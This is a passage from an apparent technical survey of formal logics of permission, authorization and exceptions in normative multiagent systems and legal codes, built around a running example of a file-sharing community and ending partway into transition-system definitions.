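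A provider can also exercise discretion by breaking the rule and accepting the penalty. This is useful when a2 knows something about a1 that a3 does not, but it is a drawback when a2 just dislikes a1, because a3 sees the same accusation in both cases and responds in the same way. The entitlement is only as strong as a2's wish to stay in good standing, which may be weak if a2 is about to leave the community.

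All of this assumes that a3 will recognise a2's violations. The provider, a2, fears a3 because each example includes a line that ranks a3's goal of recognising these violations above its reluctance to do so. Nobody watches a3, so nobody gives it a reason to have or keep this goal. Suppose that a2 hosts most of the community's files, and that a3 also has the goal of never finding its largest provider at fault. If a3 ranks this goal above recognising violations, it will dismiss every accusation against a2. The provider foresees this and enforces its ban, which locks a1 out. The definitions still entitle a1 to the file, since they do not say how a3 must rank its goals.

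A federation authority, a4, could oblige a3 to act, as in the reduction to a further level, but then nobody watches a4. A higher level helps only if its authority is less likely than a3 to have a stake in the case. In a real community, the members might control a3 by leaving or voting it out, but the model cannot represent this because a1 and a2 each decide once and a3 moves last.

King formalises a different kind of limit, which needs no enforcer. Constitutions contain rules that define what counts as changing the law. In Italy, for example, the president must promulgate a law after parliament passes it. If an authority ignores the procedure, its attempt to change the law fails, rather than counting as a punishable violation. Rules like this could stop a3 from abolishing the members' entitlement on its own, but they could not make a3 enforce it. If a2 locks a1 out, a3 can still fail a1 by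 doing nothing, since that changes no rule.

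## Checking who controls the resource and who may authorize

The provider, a2, has power over a1 because a1 depends on it, just as a3 has power over a2 because a2 depends on a3. If a1 did not need the server, a2 could still write bans and permissions, but a1 would have little reason to care about them.

### From permission to control

Boella and van der Torre argue that permissions qualify obligations, obligations depend on sanctions, and sanctions require control. Permissions announced by an agent that controls nothing therefore have no effect.

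Suppose a2 moves its files to rented storage that only the hosting company can lock. a2 can still want downloads to count as violations, but it can no longer lock anybody out. If a1 fears only the lockout, it will download the file with or without permission. The same happens if a2 keeps its server but a1 can get the file from a mirror site, because a1 no longer depends on what a2 controls. Boella and van der Torre (2003) treat this dependence as the essential precondition for issuing policies.

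The second step is too strong, because a norm can work without a sanction, as in Example 6, where a2 cared about its good standing. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the authority controls something the bearer cares about, such as the authority's own verdict.

For the third step, the 2005 version of the argument requires the authority to control the resource that the obligation concerns. Read strictly, this requirement would prevent a3 from making rules about a2's server, which a3 does not own. But a3 does make such rules, and it enforces them through a2's membership. The condition in the 2003 paper fits this case better because it requires only that the bearer of the obligation depend on the authority for something.

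Under this condition, a3 can also make rules for a1 directly. One of the global policies in the 2003 paper forbids members to distribute copyrighted files, with exclusion as the penalty. If a3 exempts a1 from that policy, a1 no longer risks exclusion, but a2 may have its own ban and can still lock a1 out. A user subject to both bans needs permission from each authority.

### Authorization by the community, permission by the provider

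The agent that controls a resource often lacks knowledge that another agent has. For example, the provider controls the server, but agent a3 knows who joined the community this morning. *Permission and Authorization in Policies for Virtual Communities of Agents* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) therefore distinguishes the roles of consuming a resource, providing it and authorizing others to use it. An agent can have several of these roles. For example, agent a2 is a provider but also a consumer when it downloads files from another provider.

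In everyday computer security, "you are permitted to read this document" and "you are authorized to read this document" mean the same thing. In a virtual community, their meanings can differ. An authorization is then a declaration by a3, which has up-to-date knowledge of the community, while a permission is still one of a2's goals about violations.

Grid computing had a system of this kind before the theory. *A community authorization service for group collaboration* (2002) describes a prototype that lets resource providers delegate some of the work of maintaining detailed access policies to the community while keeping ultimate control of their resources.

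To write this down in the 2003 model, the modeller has to deal with the order of moves. a3 decides last, so a2 cannot wait for a3's decision before judging a download. The authorization must already exist when a1 decides. Let u be the parameter "a3 has authorized a1". The provider's permission is then P1,2(x | u), which replaces a list of members that a2 would have to keep current itself. Suppose a2 also has its general ban on downloads, ranks the permission above the recognition goal of that ban and can check whether a1 has an authorization. If a1 downloads the file, a2 replies as follows:

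| | a2 has the conditional permission | a2 has only the ban |
|---|---|---|
| a3 has authorized a1 | does nothing | counts a violation and locks a1 out |
| a3 has not authorized a1 | counts a violation and locks a1 out | counts a violation and locks a1 out |

Three of the four cases look the same to a user that has lost its access, but the remedies differ. If a3 has authorized a1 but a2 has only the ban, either somebody has to change a2's policy or a3 has to make a1 entitled to access. Another certificate from a3 will not help. If a2 has the conditional permission but a1 lacks the authorization, a1 should apply to a3, since complaining to a2 would not help.

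Boella and van der Torre stress that a2 cannot fill this gap just by delegating the power to authorize to a3. Delegation determines who counts as authorized, but a2 also needs a goal that depends on who is authorized. They conclude that authorization presupposes permission. This holds for the effect of an authorization, but the act itself does not depend on a2, since a3 can sign certificates that every provider ignores.

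The provider, a2, can also include its own judgement in the rule. If r means "a1 is dangerous", the permission P1,2(x | u ∧ ¬r) covers only authorized users that a2 does not believe to be dangerous. Agent a3 then decides who belongs to the community, while a2 decides which of those members it trusts with its server.

When a single authority owns everything, the agent that would authorize a1 also judges the download. That agent can put its own condition directly in the permission, so Boella and van der Torre see no need for a separate authorization. However, the modeller should count the agents that make the decisions rather than the formal owners. If one company's registration desk and server team keep separate lists, a customer authorized by the desk can still lose access.

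### Allowed, empowered and able

"Authorize" can cause confusion here because it also means giving someone the power to change other people's standing, as when a3 authorizes a clerk to admit members. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot analysed this institutional power as a counts-as conditional, in which certain acts by certain people count, within an institution, as establishing a new state of affairs. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, give the example of a department in which the secretaries' signatures count as their employers' signatures.

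Access-control software makes it easy to overlook the difference between permission and power. A database user who has not been granted permission for an action, for example, also lacks the power to perform it. Sileno and colleagues give examples from outside computing where the two differ. Under canon law, people who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers but may no longer use them. Smoking is permitted in some places without anyone having to confer a power on the smoker.

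Practical ability is different again. The same authors mention fraud in digital markets, where the infrastructure lets traders carry out forbidden schemes because part of a scheme takes place beyond its control. In the running case, each of the three can occur without the others:

| Case | Permission | Institutional power | Practical ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member may download, but the server is down. | yes | no | no |
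| A clerk's signature still admits members, but a3 has told the clerk to stop and has locked the office. | no | yes | no |
| An outsider finds the server open and downloads despite the ban. | no | no | yes |

The clerk keeps the power to admit members even while unable to sign, because it remains true that if the clerk signs, the applicant is a member. If the clerk gets back into the office and admits a1 against orders, a1 becomes a member, and a permission for members covers it. a3 can punish the clerk, but a2 has no grounds to lock a1 out. To prevent such admissions, a3 must withdraw the power as well as forbid its use.

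Sileno and colleagues also ask when an institution should create a power. They model the institution as a collective agent with desires and a set of actions that cause or prevent things. Suppose the institution wants an outcome that does not yet hold and that no available action can bring about. Under one of their rules, if a further action would create the ability to bring the outcome about, the institution should want to take that action. A weaker version requires only that the institution not be against the outcome, so that the means are ready if needed.

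Their example is a person who is free to marry. They encode this freedom as an institution that is neither for nor against the marriage. Nobody can marry until the institution has set up a procedure, so inaction would amount to interference, and the rules imply that it should set one up.

The community's registration works the same way. If a3 announces that a1 may register but provides no way to do so, the announcement is useless, because only a3 can turn an application into membership. A download depends less on the institution, since a1 can copy a file from an open server without anybody's cooperation.

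The marriage example differs from a2's permission in another way. Under the rules of Sileno and colleagues, an institution that is against an outcome should avoid creating the means to it. A general ban leaves a2 against members' downloads even when a2 permits them, so a2 would have a reason not to build a download page for members unless it narrowed the ban.

The framework has a flaw when two people can bring about the same outcome. If y can force x into marriage, the program built on these rules correctly forbids y to do so, but it also forbids x to marry. Sileno and colleagues say this happens because the framework does not distinguish legitimate from illegitimate actors, and they leave the fix for later work.

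### Delegating the power to recognise violations

The 2003 definition assumes that a2 decides about violations itself, but a busy provider is more likely to leave this to somebody else. In *Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2006) argue that facts such as violations often follow from the action of an agent whose job is to recognise them on behalf of the normative system, rather than directly from what happened.

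Suppose a2 installs a monitoring agent, m, that reads the server's log and reports violations. a2 could set this up in three ways:

- It could give m only the goal of finding violations. m would then search the log, but its reports would have no official effect.
- It could let m's actions count as its own, as with the secretary's signature. Boella and van der Torre call this institutional empowerment, and it involves no goal of the normative system.
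- It could delegate the power to recognise violations. m's report then has the effect that a violation exists, and a2 has the goal that everybody treat it as one.

The delegation of power thus has two parts, a counts-as rule and a goal. Without the rule, m is only an informant. The goal ties m's report to the purposes of the system it serves.

Delegation also affects the permission. Definition 11 gives a2 the goal of not counting an authorized download as a violation, but m now decides what counts as one. If m knows only about the ban, it will report every download, and a2's goal won't protect authorized users unless a2 overturns the reports. The provider can oblige m not to report authorized users, just as a3 can oblige a2 to permit their downloads. It can instead limit m's power so that a report against an authorized user has no effect. This protects authorized users even if m reports them,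 but whoever acts on the reports has to check the authorizations.

Sileno and colleagues list the power to declare violations among the mechanisms that their own framework has yet to cover.

### Influence that leaves a choice

Controlling a resource does not give an authority control over the agents that use it. In this report, a controllable agent makes its own decisions, so a2 can affect what a1 does only by changing what a1 has reason to do. *The ethics of controllability as influenceability* (Sartor and Lorini, 2021) analyses control over autonomous agents, human or machine, in this way.

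Their framework is STIT logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that". In its basic form, an agent sees to it that something happens if its choice guarantees that result whatever the other agents choose. This definition fits a gate, since a2 sees to it that a1 does not download the file when it closes its server. It does not fit a ban on an open server, because a1 can still download the file.

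To cover such cases, Lorini and Sartor, in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, had added operators for how one agent's choice affects another's *rational* choices. If a1 is rational and wants the file, but wants even more to avoid a lockout, it would download the file if there were no ban. Once a2 has issued the ban, a1 does best to refrain. a1 has the same options as before, and a2 has changed only which of them is best. A permission for authorized users is also influence, because it makes downloading their best option again.

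The ban does not influence a user that values the file more than its access, because that user will download the file whether or not downloading is banned. It also does not influence a user that never wanted the file, although that user appears to obey it. Influence also depends on a1 choosing rationally and knowing about the ban.

Sartor and Lorini then ask under what conditions influence amounts to control over whether positive and negative values are realised. The difficulty for a2 is that predictions in the 2003 model run upwards, so a1 has a detailed picture of a2, but a2 has no such picture of a1. A provider that wants to choose an effective sanction has to find out what a1 cares about, and the model includes no way to do so.

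They also define causal and normative responsibility for what other agents do. Such responsibility matters for permissions as much as for bans. Suppose a1 would not have downloaded under the ban, but a2 exempts it, and the download then brings down a service that other members use. a1 chose to download, but a2's permission made downloading its best choice. The other members could reasonably ask a2 to answer for its part.

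### Norms that the bearer cannot keep

Influence works only if a1 can avoid the violation. Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, show how to find norms that agents cannot avoid violating. They start from alternating-time temporal logic, a logic of what groups of agents can bring about. It describes a system as a set of states. In each state, all the agents choose actions simultaneously, and their combined choices determine the next state. The formula ⟪A⟫φ means that the group A has a strategy that ensures φ whatever the other agents do.

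A norm in their extension lists actions that an agent or group should avoid in a given state, though the agents can still take them. The norm counts as violated if a forbidden action could have produced the change from that state to the next, even if the agents actually took a different action.

This can easily happen on a file server. Suppose a2 forbids a1 to download a file and checks only whether a copy has appeared in a1's folder. Knobbout and Dastani give three small examples with numbered actions, which can be read as three ways in which another user might interfere:

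| What a1 can do besides download | What the other user can do | Can a1 avoid a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | put a copy into a1's folder, or leave it alone | not if the other user puts a copy there |
| synchronise its folder with shared folder A or B | put a copy into A or into B | only by guessing which one is clean |
| synchronise with a shared folder, or stay offline | put a copy into the shared folder, or leave it alone | yes, by staying offline |

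If the other user can put a copy straight into a1's folder, it can force a1 to violate the ban. If a1 chooses between folders A and B, the other user cannot force a violation, because a1 could always have chosen the folder that the other user didn't fill. Knobbout and Dastani call such a set of norms *weakly self-supporting*. However, neither folder is guaranteed to be safe, because both agents choose at the same time. If a1 can stay offline, it can obey the ban whatever the other user does, and the norms are *strongly self-supporting*.

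Even then, a1 can violate the ban without downloading anything, by synchronising at the wrong moment. Norms are *unconditionally self-supporting* if every agent and group always has a choice that its norms do not list, and any such choice is safe. An agent then only has to read the norms to know how to comply. The ban on downloads would meet this condition if a2's log recorded who started each transfer and a2 judged a1 by that record.

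Knobbout and Dastani reduce the tests for weak and strong self-support to formulas of their logic. The formula for the strong version requires each group to have an obedient strategy for reaching some next state. Any next state counts, and there always is one, so the formula is true exactly when each group has an obedient strategy. A program can check such formulas in time polynomial in the number of transitions, the number of norms and the length of the formula.

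A permission cannot always fix a norm that fails. The provider could exempt copies that another user placed in a1's folder, but it would have to know who placed them. If its log recorded that, it could judge a1's own transfers directly and would not need the exemption.

The provider, a2, can be in the same position towards a3. Because a2 decides whether a download counts as a violation, it can always obey an obligation to permit downloads if a3 can see what a2 decided. If a3 judges a2 only by whether members have lost access, a hostile user can make a2 look like a violator by flooding the server and cutting members off.

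An agent can also use the logic to work out what it could achieve if others obeyed or disobeyed their norms. In the paper's main example, two trains stand at opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for one, and a norm forbids the second driver to wait. The first driver cannot guarantee that both will get through without a crash unless it knows what the second will do. If it can assume that the second driver obeys, it can wait and then go, and if it can assume that the second driver disobeys, it can go at once.

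Similarly, a1 could ask whether it has a strategy for getting the file and keeping its access, assuming that a2 obeys a3. It would not need to know a2's goals. But a1 cannot use the logic to check whether this assumption is true, because Knobbout and Dastani leave agents' goals and preferences for future research.

### Four questions before issuing a permission

Suppose a2 rents storage from a hosting company, relies on a3's authorizations and has delegated the recognition of violations to m. Before a2 tells authorized users that they may download, it needs answers to four questions.

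1. *Who controls the resource?* The hosting company can cut users off and may have rules of its own. a2 needs a contract under which the company acts on its instructions, and it should tell users about any company rule that its permission does not lift.
2. *Who recognises violations?* m does, so it needs access to a3's current authorizations. Otherwise it will report the users that a2 means to protect.
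3. *Who can sanction?* The hosting company can lock a1 out, and a3 can exclude it from the community. If either can act without waiting for a report from m, a1 may lose access without having violated any of a2's rules.
4. *Can the bearer comply?* A user that wants to download must be able to get an authorization first, which it cannot do if a3 has stopped processing applications. A user without one must be able to stay within the ban, so m should go by who started a transfer and not by who ended up with a copy.

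## Defining permission by exceptions in a set of norms

Sometimes a modeller has only a2's published rules. Without a record of whom a2 has punished or a basis for guessing which of its goals ranks highest, the modeller cannot apply Definition 11. The modeller can instead define permission by the rules themselves, as legal theorists usually do, and ask what they imply for a given situation.

### Norms as pairs

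The usual tool for this is input/output logic. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2007) starts from the view that norms are neither true nor false. People can obey or break the rule "do not download", or criticise it by appealing to another rule, but it makes no sense to call it true. Standard deontic logic nevertheless joins norms with "and", "or" and "not" as if they were statements of fact.

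Input/output logic avoids this by writing a norm as a pair (a, b), which means "in situation a, b ought to be the case". Both a and b are ordinary statements, but the pair is not. A set of norms, G, then works like a machine that takes in facts and puts out obligations. In the simplest version, the obligations for a set of facts A are

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

where Cn(A) means everything that follows from A in classical logic. The calculation has three steps:

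1. Add to the facts everything that follows from them.
2. Collect the conclusion of every norm whose condition is now among the facts.
3. Add everything that follows from those conclusions.

Suppose a2's only norm is (x, l), where x is "a1 downloads the file" and l is "a1 logs the transfer". If a1 downloads the file at night, the output is that a1 ought to log the transfer. The output does not include x, because a1 downloading the file does not mean that it ought to have done so.

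Stronger versions add reusable output, reasoning by cases, or both. Reusable output lets an obligation serve as a condition for further norms. Reasoning by cases means that if members must log their transfers and guests must log theirs, then someone known only to be either a member or a guest must log theirs too.

All these versions share a rule called strengthening of the input, by which a norm that holds in one situation also holds in every more specific one. If a2 forbids all downloads, then a2 also forbids downloads by members. This rule makes exceptions difficult to express.

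### Three kinds of permission

Makinson and van der Torre distinguish three kinds of permission. We keep the norm that anyone who downloads must log the transfer, and add a separate list P of explicit permissions. Its only entry, (q, x), means that registered members may download.

A *negative permission*, called weak permission in earlier sections, exists when the norms do not yield an obligation to the contrary. Visitors have a negative permission to download because nothing in G forbids it.

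A *static positive permission* is whatever follows from the obligations together with at most one explicit permission. Members may download because P contains that entry, and they may download at night because the permission also applies in more specific situations. With reusable output, members may also log their transfers, since they may download and anyone who downloads must log. Visitors have no static permission to download.

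Limiting permissions to one at a time prevents odd combinations. For example, Alice may drink and Alice may drive, but it doesn't follow that she may drink and drive.

A *dynamic positive permission* limits what a2 can forbid. An act has one if a new prohibition of the act would conflict with some static permission. For example, a general ban on downloads would conflict with the members' static permission to download, so downloading in general has a dynamic permission. A ban for visitors alone would not conflict with any static permission, so a2 can still issue it. Judges and users need static permissions to assess an act under the current rules, while dynamic permissions are useful to whoever writes new ones.

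The last example shows why dynamic permission can mislead a user. "Downloading is dynamically permitted" means only that a2 cannot ban everybody at once, so a visitor who takes it as an invitation to download can still be banned.

### When the code forbids what it permits

These definitions work well as long as the permissions and obligations agree. But in the running case, a2 forbids all downloads, (⊤, ¬x), and permits members to download, (q, x). By strengthening of the input, the ban also covers members, so a2's code still forbids them to download despite the permission.

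The conflict between the ban and the permission also makes the other results unreliable. To find out what members may do, the modeller combines the two, which yields both x and ¬x. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so members now have a static permission to wipe the server. Every act also becomes dynamically permitted, because the code already forbids something it permits, and so any new prohibition leaves it in conflict with a static permission.

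Logicians had faced a similar difficulty with obligations that apply after a violation. Makinson and van der Torre use an example adapted from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, in which a holiday cottage must not have a fence or a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. If there is a dog, the norms both require and forbid a fence. They also forbid the dog, which gives no guidance to an owner who cannot remove it.

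Their solution is to use only the maximal subsets of G whose output is consistent with the facts. These subsets form the *maxfamily*, and their outputs form the *outfamily*. If there is a dog at the cottage, any subset containing the first norm contradicts the facts, because that norm requires that there be no dog. Only the second norm remains, so the owner must put up a fence and a sign.

The method's result depends on how the legislator phrases the norms. If "no fence or dog" is split into two norms, "no fence" and "no dog", the ban on fences remains in a separate subset, and the outfamily has two members that contradict each other about the fence. Makinson and van der Torre leave open whether this dependence on phrasing is a virtue or a vice.

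Because the maxfamily doesn't depend on P, cutting back the norms doesn't turn permissions into exceptions. Hansen and van der Torre illustrate this with criminal law. A code forbids killing but permits killing in self-defence, unless the person killed is a policeman. The general ban is consistent with somebody acting in self-defence, so it stays in the maxfamily and the code still forbids the killing.

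### An exception with its own exception

Boella and van der Torre's repair, which Hansen and van der Torre set out, is to include the permissions when looking for the largest subsets and to rank the norms. Let k be "the agent kills", s "the agent acts in self-defence" and p "the victim is a policeman". The code then consists of:

- the general ban, (⊤, ¬k), which is an obligation
- the self-defence permission, (s, k)
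- the police ban, (s ∧ p, ¬k), which is an obligation

The police ban ranks above the self-defence permission, which ranks above the general ban. The definitions then work in four steps:

1. Find the largest sets of obligations and permissions that are acceptable in the situation. A set is acceptable if its obligations are consistent with the facts, both on their own and together with any one of its permissions. These sets are the new maxfamily.
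2. Keep only the highest-ranking of these sets, the *preffamily*.
3. To find out what is obligatory, take the output of the obligations in each remaining set. The permissions are left out here, since otherwise a permission to kill would turn into an obligation.
4. To find out what is permitted, add the permissions back one at a time and take the output again.

To rank the sets, the modeller can use Dastani and van der Torre's method of setting aside the shared norms and comparing the rest.

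| Situation | Largest acceptable sets | Preferred set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no self-defence (⊤) | general ban, self-defence permission and police ban | the same | killing is forbidden |
| self-defence (s) | general ban and police ban; self-defence permission and police ban | self-defence permission and police ban | killing is permitted |
| self-defence against a policeman (s ∧ p) | general ban and police ban; self-defence permission alone | general ban and police ban | killing is forbidden |

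If there is no self-defence, the conditions of the other two norms do not hold. All three norms can therefore stay in one set, and the general ban applies.

In the second row, the general ban yields ¬k and the permission yields k, so no acceptable set can contain both. The police ban does not apply, because its condition includes p, so a set can contain it with either of the other two norms. The set with the permission is preferred to the set with the general ban because the permission ranks higher. The only obligation in the preferred set is the police ban, which yields nothing here. Adding the permission yields k.

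When the victim is a policeman, the permission conflicts with both bans, so it cannot be in the same set as either of them. The set containing the two bans is preferred because the ban that protects policemen has priority over the permission.

Without the ranking, both sets in the second row would remain, and only one of them forbids the killing. The modeller would then have to choose which obligations to count. The killing would be forbidden if the modeller counted every obligation that appears in any remaining output, but not under the more cautious policy of counting only those that appear in all of them. Definition 11 leaves the same choice open when a2 has not ranked the permission against its ban.

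The modeller must also leave the act out of the input situation. If k is among the facts, each ban that applies contradicts them and drops out, just as the ban on dogs did once the cottage had a dog. No killing that has already happened would then violate the code. To judge a past act, the modeller has to work out what was obligatory in the situation in which the agent acted and then compare the act with those obligations.

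### Permitting what nobody has forbidden

Legal theorists disagree about how much such permissions can do. Norberto Bobbio called permissive norms subsidiary because they presuppose imperative norms that they limit. In his account, a permission can either abolish all or part of an earlier prohibition or limit one issued at the same time, as when a law contains its own exceptions. On this view, permitting something that nobody has forbidden looks pointless.

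Eugenio Bulygin answered this objection with the game of Rex, Minister and Subject, in which Rex permits hunting on Saturdays and this permission still holds after the Minister bans hunting.

Boella and van der Torre call a norm *weakly redundant* if removing it changes no obligation in any situation. When Rex issues the permission (Saturday, hunt), no norm forbids hunting, so the permission is weakly redundant. So far, the objection to permissions of this kind is correct.

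A norm is *strongly redundant* if removing it would change nothing, however the legislators extend the code. The new norms can have any rank, but the old ones keep their ranking among themselves. Once the Minister issues the ban, (⊤, ¬hunt), it conflicts with Rex's permission on Saturdays. Under the legal principle *lex superior*, a higher authority's norm prevails over a lower one's, so Rex's permission outranks the ban and the Subject may hunt on Saturdays. Without the permission, the ban would apply on Saturdays as well. The permission is therefore weakly but not strongly redundant, which answers the objection.

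The answer depends on having two authorities. In David Lewis's game, however, only the master issues commands. If later commands prevail over earlier ones (*lex posterior*), the master can cancel a permission given in advance by issuing a contrary command. The permission is then strongly redundant, and the objection holds.

Boella and van der Torre also account for each authority's competence, meaning what it has the power to regulate. They represent competence as a set of statements that an authority can make obligatory or permitted, and they add a version of strong redundancy limited to norms within the authorities' competence. If no authority were competent to issue a norm that conflicts with hunting, Rex's permission would protect the Subject only from a ban that nobody could issue.

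Hansen and van der Torre remark that strongly redundant norms are roughly those that other norms logically imply. The police ban in the killing example shows why this is only roughly true. The general ban implies that nobody may kill a policeman in self-defence, so the police ban is weakly redundant while the code contains no self-defence permission. But if the police ban ranks above the general ban, a legislator can later insert that permission between them, and then only the police ban forbids killing a policeman in self-defence. Repeating a prohibition at a higher rank can therefore have the same purpose as Rex's permission, which is to guard against a norm that may be added later.

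In the running example, a3 can take the role of Rex and a2 that of the Minister. Suppose a3's membership terms permit members to download and a2 then bans all downloads. If a3's norms outrank a2's, the ban has no effect on members. This differs from Example 6 of the 2003 paper, where a2 kept its ban but did not enforce it.

### Computing the exceptions

Searching for the largest acceptable sets can take a long time. If a code has ten prohibitions and each conflicts with a different permission, choosing one norm from each pair gives 1,024 possible sets to compare. Governatori and colleagues instead use defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion normally holds unless a contrary rule defeats it. They show that the computation in their system grows in proportion to the size of the rule set.

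They write ⇒O for a rule that creates an obligation and ⇒P for one that creates a permission, and they compare three ways of permitting something:

- *Leave the prohibition unproved.* Suppose one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires entry in an emergency, and nobody has ranked them. Neither conclusion goes through, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.
- *Use a defeater*, a rule that can block a conclusion but never supports one. A rule forbids the use of private cars on weekends with high air pollution, and a defeater for emergencies blocks the prohibition without obliging anyone to drive.
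- *Use a permissive rule.* The rule Emergency ⇒P UseCar blocks the same prohibition and also proves that the driver has permission.

Governatori and colleagues find little difference between a defeater and a permissive rule, since both conflict with opposite obligations but not with other permissions. But only permissive rules can list several permissions in order of preference. United States copyright law, for example, entitles a copyright owner to actual damages or statutory damages instead. In their formalism, the second permission on such a list can apply if an obligation contrary to the first is provable.

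They also apply the method to an Australian statute that forbids credit activities without a licence. One rule forbids credit activity and imposes 2,000 penalty units on anyone who breaks it. A second, higher-ranked rule permits the activity for licence holders. The same pattern fits a2's ban and its exception for members. The killing example only adds a third rule, the police ban, which ranks above the permission.

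This simplicity limits how rules can refer to each other. A rule's condition can mention an obligation or a permission, but its conclusion cannot be an obligation to permit something. The logic therefore cannot directly express a3's rule that a2 must permit members to download.

### Permissions that add up too easily

Governatori and colleagues concentrate on computation. In *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (2023), Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre instead study whether a modeller can derive everything that a code permits by following a fixed list of rules. They consider sixteen input/output logics, eight of which include a check against combining inconsistent norms.

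Olszewski and colleagues convert each rule for obligations into a rule for strong permissions. For example, one rule for obligations says that if x and y are both obligatory, then doing both is obligatory. In the converted rule, if x is obligatory and y is permitted, then doing both is permitted. At most one premise can be a permission, so Alice's permission to drink and her permission to drive don't combine into a permission to do both. For seven of the sixteen logics, they prove that the converted rules yield every strong permission. The proof requires that any derivation can be rewritten to use each norm only once, because a derivation that needed the same permission twice would eventually have to combine two permissions in one step, which the rules do not allow.

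They offer no such result for weak permission. A weak permission comes from the absence of a norm, so establishing one requires showing that the prohibition cannot be derived.

The consistency check matters for people with two roles, such as someone who is a citizen of both Luxembourg and Poland. Luxembourg obliges its citizens to vote in European elections, Poland only permits it, and nobody may vote twice. Without the check, the obligation and the permission would combine into a permission to vote as a citizen of both countries.

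Olszewski and colleagues also define an "obligation with exceptions", which holds when the norms yield an obligation and no strong permission to the contrary exists. Their example is a street where parking is forbidden except on weekends. On a Saturday, the norms still yield the prohibition, but the permission to park cancels it.

The definition is much simpler than a search for the largest sets, but it does not work in the original input/output logics. There, the weekend permission and the parking ban together yield a contradiction, from which every permission follows. On Saturdays, the definition would therefore also cancel every other obligation, including one not to litter. It works only in a logic that prevents this, such as one whose output does not include everything that follows from the norms' conclusions.

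The other limit is that permissions always override bans. In the killing example, the self-defence permission also covers the more specific case in which the victim is a policeman, where it cancels both bans. Because the definition does not rank norms, the legislator would have to add "and the victim is not a policeman" to the permission to restore the protection of policemen.

In *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation*, Stolpe also gives explicit permissions priority over obligations. His theory removes just enough from the obligations to allow for the permissions, using a method that logicians developed for giving up beliefs. He replaces static and dynamic permission with new notions, which avoids the disputed inference from "members may download" to a permission for downloading in general.

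### Approval and disapproval as effects

The theories described so far treat a prohibition as a norm about an act and do not cover what happens to somebody who breaks it. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that the basic legal norm connects unwanted behaviour with a sanction. In *Permission in a Kelsenian Perspective* (2023), Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor turn this idea into a logic by treating the connection as something like cause and effect. They use a version of input/output logic in which some norms have a *disapproval* as their conclusion and others an *approval*.

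In their example set of park rules, bringing a motor vehicle into the park triggers one disapproval, and a further norm classifies motorbikes as motor vehicles. Walking on the lawn triggers an approval, but walking in a flower bed triggers a different disapproval. An act is obligatory if omitting it brings about a disapproval, and strongly permitted if doing it brings about an approval.

The second definition needs a safeguard because, by strengthening of the input, walking on the lawn and killing somebody still triggers the approval for walking on the lawn. Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore permit only the weakest condition that triggers an approval. Here that condition is walking on the lawn, so the permission does not cover walking on the lawn and killing somebody.

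Of the theories in this section, this one comes closest to the 2003 definition. Disapproval implies that the authority is committed to punishing the act, and approval implies a commitment not to punish it, much as Definition 11 gives a2 the goal of not counting a download as a violation. Each norm also has its own disapproval, so a member who downloads during an overload does not trigger the punishment for non-members. With a single violation variable, the member could trigger it. But disapproval here is a causal effect of the act, whereas in the 2003 model a2 decides whether to count the download as a violation, and may decide wrongly or not at all.

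An approval also does not cancel a disapproval. If downloading triggers a disapproval and downloading as a member triggers an approval, a member's download triggers both. Ciabattoni and colleagues classify this as a conflict in which members can avoid the disapproval only by giving up their permission, and they leave ways of resolving it to future research. For now, a modeller can avoid the conflict by applying the ban only to non-members.

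### The running case without beliefs and goals

The modeller can express a2's policy in Boella and van der Torre's ranked version with only the ban (⊤, ¬x), the permission (q, x) and a ranking that places the permission above the ban. If a1 is a member, the two norms conflict and the permission overrides the ban, so a1 may download. If a1 is not a member, or if nothing is known about its membership, the ban applies.

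For some purposes this improves on Definition 11. A permission for members automatically covers members who download at night, and a single norm can cover "members or invited guests". Because the ban drops out altogether, a2's code no longer contains an obligation that opposes a member's download, so even a respectful member can use the permission.

The definitions, however, do not specify whose version of the facts to use. Suppose again that a1 is a member but a2's list is out of date. The code permits the download if the modeller enters a1's actual membership, but forbids it if the modeller enters what a2's list contains. Running the calculation with each set of facts exposes the disagreement, which is useful in an audit. But a1 needs to know which facts a2 will use, so it needs a view about what a2 believes.

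The norms also do not describe what a2 will do. The modeller can add a norm for a2, such as (q ∧ x, ¬v), where v is "a2 counts the download as a violation". The code then yields an obligation for a2 not to count a member's download as a violation, but a1 cannot predict from the code whether a2 will comply. A provider that ignores its own rules can publish the same code as one that follows them, and the definitions in this section give a1 the same permission in both cases.

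## Defining permission by actions, outcomes and agreements

A program cannot read a provider's goals, so it cannot check Definition 11 directly. Several recent definitions of permission rely only on material a program can read, such as a list of the actions open to each agent or a log of what the agents said and did. A modeller can use these definitions to test a policy before anyone acts on it, audit an action afterwards, or check each action of a language-model agent just before it happens.

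### Labelling actions as permitted

Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, starts from a transition system, which is a map of how several agents can together move the world from one state to another. For each state, the modeller lists:

- the facts that hold
- the actions available to each agent
- the actions each agent may take, of which there is always at least one
- the possible next states for every combination of actions, again always at least one

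Agents can still take actions that are not permitted, so violations are possible. The modeller specifies which actions are permitted, and Shi's definitions do not depend on where these permissions come from.

*Norm-regulated Transition System Situations* (Hjelmblom, 2013) defines permission by prohibiting certain kinds of change in systems where one agent acts at a time. An action can keep a condition such as "the server is up" true, make it true, make it false or keep it false. Each norm prohibits a combination of these four types of transition, and any action that no norm prohibits is permitted. Of the sixteen possible combinations, Hjelmblom keeps nine, including the one that prohibits nothing, because the other seven would leave an agent with no permitted action in some states. For example, a norm against both keeping the server up and taking it down would forbid every action while the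 server is up.

*Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (Sergot, 2008) distinguishes a designer's norms for the whole system from norms that guide a single agent. Shi's labels apply to single agents, so two users who each take only permitted actions can still bring down a server together. A modeller therefore also has to consider what outcomes the permitted actions can lead to.

### Ensuring and admitting an outcome

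As in STIT logic, an action *ensures* an outcome if the outcome holds in every possible next state, whatever the other agents do. It *admits* the outcome if the outcome holds in at least one of those states.

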